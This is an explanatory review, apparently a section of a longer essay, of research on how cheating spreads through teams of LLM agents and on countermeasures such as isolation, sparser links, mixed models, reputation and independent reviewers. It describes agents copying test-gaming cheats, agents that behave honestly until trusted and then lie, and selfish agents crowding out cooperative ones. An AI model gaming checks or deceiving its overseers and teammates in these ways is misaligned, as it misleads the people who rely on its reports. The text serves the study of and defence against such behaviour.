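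But a group can still abandon a good first answer. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, had groups of three agents answer reasoning puzzles privately before discussing them. When exactly one agent was right at the start, the group's average score ended below that agent's original score in about half the runs. Changes suggested by research on human groups, such as revealing all the first answers, brought only modest gains. A useful test for cheating would compare teams that open the record at once with teams that open it only after everyone has submitted something. If the delay helps, fewer agents should be cheating at the end as well as in the first round.

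### Changing contact

Complete separation would prevent copying, but it is harder to achieve than it looks. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart in July 2026, and Wu and colleagues found that several public systems for testing agents let separate runs share things such as a network or a workspace. They recommend checking directly whether information written in one run can reach another. Such a check can show that a particular channel is closed, but it can't rule out others. Separated agents are also still alike, so copies that would cheat on their own will still cheat.

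Separating agents also stops them from learning from one another. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The comparison favours the forum, because its agents used about four times as much text and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had assigned areas. About half of the 266 flaws lay outside those areas, and inside them the two methods were about equally efficient per flaw. Still, agents on the forum built tools and learned to specialise. Giving both groups the same budget and the same freedom to search would better show how much agents lose by working separately.

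Sparser links between agents are a compromise. In the example with 30% adoption, cutting the number of readers from six to three reduces the average number of new adopters per adopter from 1.8 to 0.9, which is enough to stop the spread. It would do much less against an accepted cheat. Even if we count only the 52-percentage-point increase in cheating that such a cheat caused among gpt-5.6-luna agents, two readers per cheat would be just enough for it to spread. Where agents copy that readily, a team would also have to change the record or the agents.

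Sparser links between agents may limit the spread of bad behaviour. Papadopoulos and colleagues' mind viruses spread much less when the first infected agent could reach the team only through one other agent. Fewer links may also slow the spread of good behaviour. In Hsing and colleagues' team discussions, where everyone heard every argument, one seed in five agents had a large effect. In a trading simulation where agents met in pairs, seeds had to make up half the population before ordinary agents began to trade better among themselves. The two settings differ in other ways, so links may not explain the gap. But warnings also travel along links, so researchers should plant a cheat and a warning in the same networks, vary the number of links, and measure how far each spreads. They could also try restricting access to code while sending warnings to everybody.

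Mixing models is another way to reduce adoption. If half of the six agents that read a cheat run on a model that never copies it, spread in the example again falls from 1.8 to 0.9. But it is hard to know which model to use, since Vaid's results and those of Hu and colleagues favoured different developers' models. Agents can also influence agents that run on other models. Hsing and colleagues' trained Qwen agent also persuaded Llama and Mistral agents.

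Mixing models also has a drawback in discussions. Tak and colleagues found that it helped only because it produced more varied first answers. Groups with two kinds of small open model usually improved more on average than groups with one, but they also fell short of their best member's first answer more often. The song market doesn't show whether mixed groups herd less, because Hashemi and colleagues used a single model in each population. Rerunning Vaid's networks with different mixtures would show whether resistant agents protect the others or simply don't cheat.

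Wu and colleagues suggest comparing four otherwise identical groups: one with specially trained agents, one with isolated agents, one with agents that are both and one with agents that are neither. Repeating all four with a safer record would make eight groups and allow a direct comparison of all three approaches.

### Reputation, courts and rewards

Changing agents may achieve little if people reward the ones that behave badly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose agents played games in which selfish behaviour benefited individuals but hurt the group. Users could copy the choices of others whose agents scored higher. In larger groups, selfish agents took over and everyone ended up worse off. Something similar could happen on a coding project, where a manager who looked only at tests passed would prefer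 A to B. Several of the models that Hu and colleagues used to assign work did choose a cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent.

Anthropic argues that better agents won't be enough, because people rely on institutions as well as their own judgement. People who lie risk their reputations. Courts give less weight to witnesses who have something to gain, but protect a lone witness, and in peer review, critics challenge an author's claims. These institutions help catch misplaced trust and misplaced doubt, even though they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. Agents have no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to, and no colleagues who remember them.

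This is a promising way to heed objectors without heeding liars, but Anthropic hasn't tested it. Reputation would also work differently for agents. A company can copy or reset an agent at will, so a bad record may belong to an agent that no longer exists, and reputation may not affect how an agent with fixed weights behaves. A track record could still help teammates. If D could see that audits had reversed three of A's last ten acceptances, it would have a reason to check A's next one.

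Researchers could test this by showing some teams each member's past errors and hiding them from other teams. Some agents in the test should behave honestly until they have earned trust, then start to lie. A court could simply be an independent reviewer with access to the calendar and the instructions. C could appeal to this reviewer when A's extra line is accepted into the record. The court would be worth having if it upheld most sound complaints and dismissed most false ones before many other agents had copied the code.
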